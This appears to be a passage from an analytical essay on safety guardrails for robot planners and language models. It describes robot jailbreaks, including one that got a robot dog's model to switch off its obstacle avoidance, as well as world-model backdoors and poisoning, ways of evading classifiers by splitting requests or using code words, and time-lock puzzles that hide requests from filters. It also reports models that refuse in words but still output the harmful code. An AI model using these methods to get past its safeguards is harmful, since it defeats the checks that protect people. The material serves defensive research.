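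The attack that left out details is the most informative about planners. After the robot refused, the researchers asked for the same movements without stating the purpose. Such a request contains no sign of harm to trigger a refusal, since walking forward is harmless unless someone is in the way. A guardrail cost on the predicted distance to people would score a collision the same whether or not the purpose was stated. But it would not stop the robot from delivering a bomb on its back unless the state recorded what the robot was carrying and the cost accounted for it.

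The Go2 also shows how a user can disable a fixed safety measure. The dog had a system for avoiding obstacles, but its language model could call a function that switched the system off. Robey and colleagues got the model to call that function by reading code aloud, and the dog would then walk into anything in its path. LeCun's guardrail has to be one that neither the user nor the goal translator can change.

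The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes another failure, in which the model refuses a command in words but still outputs the code that carries it out. Testers of a goal translator would therefore have to check the goals it produces as well as its replies. According to the survey, automated attacks such as RoboPAIR need a lot of computing and considerable access to the target. The fixed template needed neither and worked on the Go2 in 31 of 35 attempts.

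The language models in these robots are now at least two years old. The best chatbot services have become much harder to jailbreak since then, but that improvement may not carry over to robot commands.

### A guardrail that never receives the request

Several of the same researchers then built RoboGuard, which comes nearer than any other system discussed here to a direct test of LeCun's immunity claim. Ravichandran and colleagues separated the safety rules from the language model that takes the user's orders:

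1. The designers write rules in ordinary words and list the actions that the robot can take. In the main experiments the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot works, a second language model reads the rules and the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and the connections between them. This trusted model never sees the user's request. It writes constraints for this particular map.
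3. A program turns the constraints into a checker and runs the proposed plan through it, one action at a time.
4. If the plan passes, the robot executes it. Otherwise the program replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

The trusted model writes in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. G means "always", F means "eventually" and ! means "not":

```
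G( !goto(region_1) )                    never go to region 1
G( goto(door) → F( !goto(door) ) )      do not go to the door and stay there
```

A plan that ends with the robot parked in the doorway breaks the second constraint, so this kind of rule could catch the request that the kettle robot's distance rule missed. The designers can write "do no harm" without mentioning doors and rely on the trusted model to classify blocking this door as harmful.

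Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan satisfies the constraints whatever plan the first language model proposes. In the terms used earlier, they guarantee an acceptable forecast for every prompt. They state that safety then depends on whether the constraints match what the designers meant.

They tested this in simulation with Robey and colleagues' seven harmful tasks. Ten phrasings of each task in three kinds of environment gave 210 trials per attack. In the adaptive attacks, RoboPAIR worked against the guarded robot itself and received increasing amounts of information about the guardrail. These are the shares of trials in which the robot executed an unsafe plan:

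| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Role-play template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adaptive, sees whether each plan passed | | 2.5% |
| Adaptive, also sees the map | | 2.9% |
| Adaptive, also sees the constraints | | 3.8% |
| Adaptive, sees all of these | | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks. On a real Jackal, it cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 100 percent to zero across 35 harmful requests. That sample is small. If the attack's true success rate were 8 percent, all 35 attempts would still fail about one time in twenty.

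The adaptive attacks also had to work differently. The researchers told the attacking model that a new fictional story would not get past the guardrail, and that it should instead steer the robot towards places with no constraint. The success rate rose only slightly, from 2.3 to 5.2 percent, which is good evidence that separating the guardrail from the request helps a great deal against jailbreaks.

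RoboGuard differs from LeCun's planner in two ways. A language model writes its plans without a search to minimize a task cost, so the system doesn't go through thousands of plans and risk selecting one that the guardrail misjudges. Its constraints also apply to named actions and places rather than to predicted positions. Checking a plan against "Do not go to region 1", for example, doesn't require predicting where the robot's arm will be in two seconds. The low failure rates may therefore be harder to match in a planner that relies on learned predictions.

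### Who interprets the rules

Because the checker enforces every constraint correctly, RoboGuard's remaining failures come from constraints that the trusted model got wrong or never wrote. The model had trouble with rules about the order of events, like the one for the door, and with objects whose danger depends on their use, such as the hammer in some trials, which can be a weapon as well as a tool.

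The quality of the interpretation strongly affects how often attacks succeed. In an office building, RoboPAIR succeeded in 4.3 percent of trials against the full system. When the trusted model had to write its constraints without reasoning first, the rate rose to 12.8 percent. When its sampling was also made more random, the rate reached 25.7 percent. The rules, the checker and the proof were the same in all three versions. The trusted model was GPT-4o, and a newer model might well write better constraints.

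The constraints also depend on the map. In one demonstration, a user told the robot to collide with a person, but the map contained no people yet, so the trusted model wrote no constraint and the robot was free to explore. After the robot found a person and added them to the map, the trusted model wrote a constraint that kept the robot away. If the robot's object detector had missed the person, the trusted model would not have written that constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures.

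Their adaptive attackers could read the map but not change it. In a real building, a visitor can move furniture, cover a person with a blanket or put up a misleading sign. If the map includes text that the robot reads from signs, the visitor can get text to the trusted model without sending it a message. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) lists the interpretation of constraints among the things such a safety check has to trust, along with the estimate of the current state, the learned dynamics and the risk thresholds.

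Somebody also has to decide which rules apply. For a simulated disaster, Ravichandran and colleagues removed the privacy rule, because a rescue robot has to look for people, and added a rule against obstructing rescuers. With these rules, RoboPAIR succeeded in 2.5 percent of trials, down from 97.5 percent without the guardrail. They changed the rules before the robot started work. If a robot instead changed its rules whenever a user reported an emergency, a user could jailbreak it by reporting a false one to remove the privacy rule.

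### Attacks on the world model

An attacker can corrupt a planner's predictions without changing its goal, rules or map. Suppose the kettle robot's short route passes 0.3 metres from the child. The route's guardrail cost is 0.7, above the limit of 0.2, so the robot takes a detour. Now suppose the manufacturer downloaded a world model that an attacker had trained to lose track of the child whenever a certain sticker is in view. With the sticker on the wall, the model predicts a distance of 3 metres, the short route's guardrail cost drops to zero, and the robot takes that route.

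A model that behaves normally until a chosen signal appears has a backdoor. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, put one into LeWM. They changed only the world model, and left the search method, the goals and the test data untouched. Their signal was a mark in the camera image, and these are the planner's success rates:

| Task | Original model | Backdoored model, no mark | Backdoored model, with mark |
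|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 81% | 78% | 11% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 87% | 29% |
| PushT | 90% | 82% | 1% |
| Cube | 72% | 67% | 25% |

While the mark was in view, the planner mostly chose an action the researchers had picked in advance, and it returned to its original goal once the mark disappeared. The same mark did not steer planners with clean models towards that action. A buyer who tested the backdoored model on ordinary images would have seen only a modest loss of performance. Moderate retraining on clean data left the backdoor in place, and enough retraining to remove it also made the planner much worse at its tasks.

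Attackers can sometimes change a planner's behavior by falsifying its sensor readings, without changing the model. In *TRAP*, Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) left the weights and training data alone and added an optimized patch to the camera image to change how the agent ranked its imagined futures. For TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model, the patch cut the reward by 92 to nearly 100 percent on three simulated movement tasks, while a random patch cut it by 2 to 51 percent. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) also lowered the rewards of world-model agents on many games and control tasks by altering only the agents' input images.

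Rathbun and colleagues directly measured how a world model ranked two action sequences, one suited to the agent's real situation and one suited to a different situation. After they slightly altered the image, the model predicted a higher reward for the wrong sequence in 63 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the task. They also altered images so that a model mispredicted the effect of each action, for example by reversing its direction. This reduced planning success considerably on one task and only a little on another.

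An attacker can do lasting damage to a planner by poisoning its training data. Hu (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, corrupted the data used to update a world model and substantially worsened the resulting plans. The false data stayed close to real data and got past the defenses tested, although none was designed for this attack. A robot that keeps learning in its owner's kitchen would be exposed to the same kind of attack, because the owner controls much of what it experiences.

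Inspecting the training data may not reveal an attack. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, an attacker can pair a normal-looking scene with the wrong future, so inspectors would have to check that the future follows from the scene, as well as checking each separately. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes recordings of visibly safe robot behaviour that become harmful only after a world model has used them to generate more training data.

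Of these results, the one closest to a guardrail failure comes from self-driving. In an example from *BadDreamer* (2026), a driving system with a clean world model plans to avoid an oncoming delivery rider, but when the world model is backdoored, the rider vanishes from the predicted future and the same system plans to carry on towards them.

None of these experiments included a guardrail cost, and most took place in simulation. Many also gave the attacker full access to the model. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that physical trials have recorded altered predictions and plans but no crashes. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* proposes that future tests count the plans that a system predicts to be safe but that turn out unsafe when executed.

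Rathbun and colleagues defended DINO-WM and LeWM by retraining their encoders to give an altered image nearly the same state as the original, which almost fully restored planning. Retraining the predictor helped little, because it can't distinguish situations to which the encoder assigns the same state. DINO-WM also resisted some attacks better than LeWM, probably because it receives the agent's true position in addition to the image. This supports giving a robot separate sensors, although attacks meant only to disrupt planning still worked on DINO-WM.

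Riaño and colleagues found that a detector can identify the mark that activates their backdoor but can't give the planner an alternative action. The kettle robot could then carry out a safe default, but only one it had checked before the mark appeared, because any new check would rely on the corrupted predictions.

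## Language models that apply a safety score at inference time

Few robots have a guardrail yet, but some language models already run alongside a program that scores their answers for safety and can block them. LeCun calls the reward model from preference training very similar to a planner's objective, and a developer can use one like a planner's cost by keeping it running after release. Users can't change how these programs score answers, and testers have spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. These systems therefore offer the best evidence so far on how well a fixed safety score withstands people trying to defeat it. However, they score text and don't predict what happens after someone reads it.

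### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest design is called best-of-N, and it leaves the language model as it is:

1. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, each a separate draw from p(y|x).
2. One scoring model gives every answer a task cost, and another gives it a safety cost.
3. The program discards answers whose safety cost is over a limit and sends the remaining answer with the lowest task cost.

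A variant of step 3 adds the two costs with a weight λ, which makes the safety cost a soft penalty. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) compares both versions with its own method. The weighted version didn't keep all its answers within the limit, and it was too cautious with answers that were already safe.

Best-of-N can only choose from what the model writes. An answer has to turn up among the N draws before the program can pick it, so

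```
chance of sending y  ≤  N · p(y|x)
```

Suppose a jailbreak has reduced the probability of a safe answer to one in a thousand. If the program samples 16 answers, it finds a safe one at most 1.6 percent of the time. Otherwise all 16 are harmful, and the program should reject them and send a standard refusal.

The same bound limits how much the search can exploit errors in the score. A harmful answer that the safety model misjudges becomes at most 16 times more likely. The cross-entropy method has no such limit, because it repeatedly moves its samples towards plans that score well.

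Still, as in a planner's search, more candidates mean more chances for an error. If all the answers are harmful and the safety model wrongly passes one in a hundred, then at least one of 16 answers will pass about 15 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

### Spending a safety budget token by token

Constrained decoding applies the safety score while the model is generating text. Ji and colleagues treat generation as a planning problem in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token to the end. The next state is simply the old text plus the new token, so this planner, unlike a robot's, needs no learned world model to predict it.

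Each token t has a safety cost c_t that is never negative, and the whole answer has a budget d. The program keeps track of what is left:

```
z_0 = d
z_(t+1) = ( z_t − c_t ) / γ
```

Here γ is a discount factor. When it is 1, the program simply subtracts each cost. If the budget is 10 and four tokens cost 0, 4, 0 and 7, the remaining budget goes from 10 to 10, 6, 6 and −1. Ji and colleagues then change the task cost so that overspending is never worthwhile:

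```
new task cost  =  task cost     if z_t > 0
                  infinity      if z_t ≤ 0
```

They prove that if the best policy under this new cost has a finite expected cost, it keeps its answers within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. A policy that exceeded the budget even once in a billion answers would have an infinite expected cost, because a billionth of infinity is still infinite. This guarantee is much stronger than the limit on average harm that Pandit and colleagues enforced.

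The theorem is about the computed cost. If c_t is zero for every token of a harmful answer, that answer fits any budget. The theorem also assumes that some policy can stay within the budget and that the system has found the best one, which no program can do by checking every possible text. The working system, InferenceGuard, approximates it:

1. The language model writes several continuations, each a block of tokens long.
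2. A small network, the critic, reads the language model's internal state and the remaining budget. It predicts whether the finished answer will stay within the budget, and what its task cost will be.
3. The program gives a large penalty to any continuation that the critic doesn't expect to stay within the budget. It ranks the others by predicted task cost and keeps the best few.
4. It repeats this until the answers are complete, then ranks them by their actual costs.
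5. If every continuation fails, it rules out the tokens it has already tried at those positions and samples again.

On a standard set of test prompts, InferenceGuard kept 91.04 percent of answers within the budget for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100 percent for Beaver-7B-v3, which had been safety-trained. The Alpaca result shows how far the working system can fall short of the theorem. Ji and colleagues measured safety with the same kind of cost that the search tries to keep low, so both figures are based on computed costs rather than human judgments.

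Ji and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They think their method could extend to jailbreaks, but leave open whether the guarantee would still hold. The proof does not depend on how a user words the prompt, so the weak points would probably be the cost model and the search. A jailbreak might produce text that the cost model scores incorrectly, or make safe continuations so rare that the program never samples one.

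### Classifiers that watch the conversation

Companies more often use separate classifiers that only decide whether to block an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier for the prompt and one for the answer. Both are trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permitted content. The second classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop the answer partway.

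Blocking every answer that scores above a threshold gives a language model the same guarantee that a planner gets from checking its final plan, so an attacker has to find a harmful answer with an acceptable score.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways testers got past safety classifiers. Some broke a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in code words that only made sense together with the prompt, so a classifier that read only the answer did not detect the harm. Attacks like these can also make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent.

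The code words are a version of the earlier problem with "Yes, in equal parts", an answer that is harmless or deadly depending on the question. Cunningham and colleagues address it with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. The attacker now writes part of what the classifier reads, so it is less independent than LeCun wants a guardrail to be. It was still harder to defeat than the older pair of classifiers.

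Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive, so the final system has two stages:

1. A linear probe reads the activations of the guarded model at every token and computes a score z_probe.
2. If that score is high, a separate language model reads the exchange and computes z_classifier. This happened for about 5.5 percent of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores and blocks the answer if the result is over a threshold:

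```
z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier
```

The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one open model, a probe takes 377,000 operations per token and a small external classifier takes 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe took some care, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. The researchers average the probe's score over 16 tokens, then weight the loss at each position t by

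```
w_t = exp( z̄_t / τ ) / Σ exp( z̄_s / τ )
```

where z̄_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is a temperature, which they set to 1. If the score is −3 in a harmless opening and 4 in a harmful passage, the passage counts about 1,100 times as much. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without much penalty, although the label for the whole exchange is "harmful".

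For each system, paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Compute, relative to the first | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
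|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute column compares the classifiers with each other. The 2025 system increased the compute needed to run the guarded model by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare that refusal rate with the new system's 0.05 percent, about one request in 2,000. However, their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent, which means much of the improvement came before the new design.

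The savings in compute are clear, but the gain in security is less certain than the table suggests. If the final system were as easy to attack as the first, 198,000 independent attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12 percent chance of producing one or none.

No tester found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions at half detail or better, in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Paid testers found no such attack on the previous version either. But experts outside that programme did find universal jailbreaks in the previous version, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards on most questions in a field. The experts needed considerable effort and automated tools to find them.

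Published defenses often do much worse once attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in documents. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the papers introducing most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. A low attack success rate in a defense's own paper is therefore weak evidence unless the testers knew how the defense worked and had time to adapt their attacks.

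The constitution shapes a classifier's training examples, and the trained classifier then computes a score from the exchange. A model that instead reasons about written safety rules before it answers does not compute such a score. If it can read the user's prompt, which RoboGuard's trusted model cannot, a persuasive prompt can influence how it interprets the rules.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

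Safety filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, because a filter of the same size could double the computation needed for every answer. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that some models can't be made safe by a faster filter that reads only the prompt.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but which take a long time to solve. The classic puzzle hides a message behind a number such as

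```
2^(2^t)  mod N,    with N = p · q
```

where p and q are large primes and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. To compute the number, a solver starts with 2 and squares it t times. Extra computers don't help much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The person who made the puzzle knows p and q, and can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If N is 11 · 13 = 143 and t is 10, the exponent shrinks from 1,024 to 64, and either way the answer is 16. In a real puzzle, t can be in the billions.

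Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in a harmless-looking prompt:

1. A program that writes harmless prompts makes random choices as it goes, such as which word to use next.
2. The attacker replaces its random numbers with a puzzle that contains the harmful request. The puzzle looks random, so the prompt looks like any other.
3. The language model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.
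4. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that such puzzles exist, meaning that no shortcut lets an outsider solve them early. It also needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, to make the puzzles look random. Most cryptographers accept both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

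Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this weakness exists, but they do not show that Claude or GPT has it. They designed their model to look for puzzles and solve them. They argue that a filter imposed from outside, for example by a regulator, has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough.

They also prove that a filter that reads the answer as well as the prompt can fail even if it has more computing time than the model. This theorem applies when the harm itself is hard to recognize, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. It doesn't apply when a filter can easily recognize the harm, as it might with a plainly written bomb recipe.

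In a small experiment, 34 percent of 1,097 jailbreak prompts got past Llama Guard 2, a filter with eight billion parameters, and 79 percent got past a smaller one, ShieldGemma. Encoding the prompts raised the share that got past Llama Guard 2 to between 66 and 88 percent. These filters date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones, but they show a simple form of the weakness, in which the language model could decode text that the filter didn't understand.

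Ball and colleagues conclude that filters can't ensure safety without access to a model's internals. Anthropic's probe has that access and uses activations from after the model has done the heavy computation of interpreting the prompt, so neither theorem covers it. The probe could still fail to detect an unlocked request, since the model might represent the request in a form that the probe wasn't trained to recognize.

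### A guardrail simpler than the world model

A planner's guardrail cost will nearly always be simpler than its world model. For the kettle robot it was one line, max(0, 1 − d), while even the small world model LeWM has 15 million parameters. The theorem about prompts doesn't carry over directly, because the guardrail doesn't depend on predicting from the request what the robot will do. The world model predicts the result, and the guardrail is computed from the distance d in that prediction. If someone hid a request to scald the child inside a puzzle and the goal translator solved it, the plan would still bring the kettle too close to the child, and the guardrail would penalize it.

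A goal translator with its own refusals is more exposed to jailbreaks. If a small filter checks requests before a larger model translates them, that filter is in the same position as the filter in the theorem, and a user could word a request to hide its purpose from the filter.

The theorem about answers has a closer counterpart in planning. Suppose a user asks the robot to press a long sequence of buttons on a control panel. The world model may correctly predict the robot's finger on every button without predicting what the panel will do. If the result is harmful, neither the world model nor the guardrail can detect it, and a more complex guardrail won't help, because the predicted state leaves out the consequences. Ball and colleagues did not study planners, so this is an analogy and doesn't follow from their theorem. LeCun's proposed chatbot would face the problem in the theorem itself,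 because its actions are answers.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a commercial model went offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement about how much a jailbreak matters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both for everyone.

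Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the government's report, told *The Atlantic* that Fable 5 refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it, and that some manual steps followed (quoted in Willison, 2026). She thought the model was working as intended. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

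In its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that perfect resistance was probably not possible for any developer. It added that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, according to the full text in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026).

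Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who leads the Hyperon project, reports second-hand in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing* that the government then offered to let Fable 5 return if Anthropic made it impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic's timeline doesn't mention such a condition. If the government did set that condition, it settled for less when it lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In its announcement, Anthropic repeated that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

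Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these false refusals by setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A planner's designers would do the same by lowering the guardrail limit from τ to τ − δ. With this margin, an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches behaviour that is probably harmless. Anthropic interprets the jailbreaks reported by the end of June this way.

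Asking for a review of code and asking for a fix may yield much the same information, because a fix reveals where the vulnerability was. A score that ignored the wording of the request would treat the two alike. It could allow both, and help some attackers, or block both, and deny programmers help with repairing their own code. Denying users access to the score doesn't settle which is better.

The right score for an answer can also change over time. In a later explanation of its safeguards, Anthropic says that it wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to allow much of the rest. Its draft 0-to-4 scale for rating jailbreaks also depends on what other tools can find. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have rated as serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it. Today it would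 rate 0, since every scanner detects the flaw. Designers therefore have to keep revising a cost against helping hackers, whereas a cost against scalding children never needs this kind of revision.

### Goertzel's case for formal verification

Goertzel agrees that no system can be immune to jailbreaks, but thinks developers could do better by combining language models with formal verification, in which a program uses logic to check what code or text does. He distinguishes attacks that override a model's instructions from attacks in which the model helpfully follows instructions and produces something dangerous. His proposal mainly addresses the second kind, and he thinks the Fable 5 case is an example of it.

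He argues that developers should measure success over whole campaigns of prompts. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of getting through, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 3,000 will. An attacker may also spread a harmful task over many prompts, none of which is dangerous alone.

In his design, the language model writes an answer, and the system holds back anything risky until it has checked it:

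1. Several programs translate the answer into a formal description of what it does, what it needs, and what they couldn't determine. Some are language models, some analyse code without running it, and some run the code in an isolated environment.
2. Any of them can report a danger, but none can clear the answer just by finding nothing wrong.
3. A logic system combines the reports with information about the user, such as proof of who owns the code. This proof can't come from the prompt, because an attacker could have written it.
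4. The system releases the answer, blocks it or changes it, and checks any changed version again.

For a request like the one in the Fable 5 case, the system could release the repaired code and a test for it but withhold instructions for exploiting the flaw. The logic system also keeps separate numbers for how safe an answer seems and how strong the evidence for that judgment is, so it can treat an answer that nobody has properly checked differently from one that passed many checks.

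This approach is closer to LeCun's guardrail than an ordinary classifier is, because it scores what an answer would enable someone to do. If the answer is computer code, the system can run it instead of relying on a learned prediction of what it does, although malicious code may behave differently outside a test environment. For ordinary text, language models would do much of the translation into logic, and an attacker could try to make them mistranslate. The verifier would then prove that the wrong description was safe. To guard against this, Goertzel would reconstruct the answer from its description, compare the reconstruction with the original, and count anything unexplained as a risk, but he admits that no such method is certain to capture what an answer does.

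Letting any one checker raise an alarm would also increase false refusals. If 20 independent checkers each wrongly object to 0.5 percent of harmless answers, at least one objects to about 9.5 percent. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05 percent of traffic. Goertzel's proposal would reduce false refusals by checking only answers that already look risky and changing many of them instead of blocking them. His post gives no test results, so the actual rate is unknown.

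Using several checkers helps most if they make different mistakes. Goertzel thinks one company's checkers will tend to make the same ones, so he prefers open models, for which outside experts could write verifiers in their own fields. Cunningham and colleagues' results partly support him. Errors made by their probe and external classifier were more independent of each other than those made by two external classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier blocked more jailbreaks. But the probe and classifier came from the same company, so some of the variety he wants is available without making the model open.

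Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a verifier. Goertzel replies that determined attackers would get a comparable model anyway, and that defenders would benefit more because most people would use the protected version. He limits this argument to software, where people can repair the damage and the skills used to find a flaw also help to fix it. He excludes engineered pathogens because an attacker would need to succeed only once.
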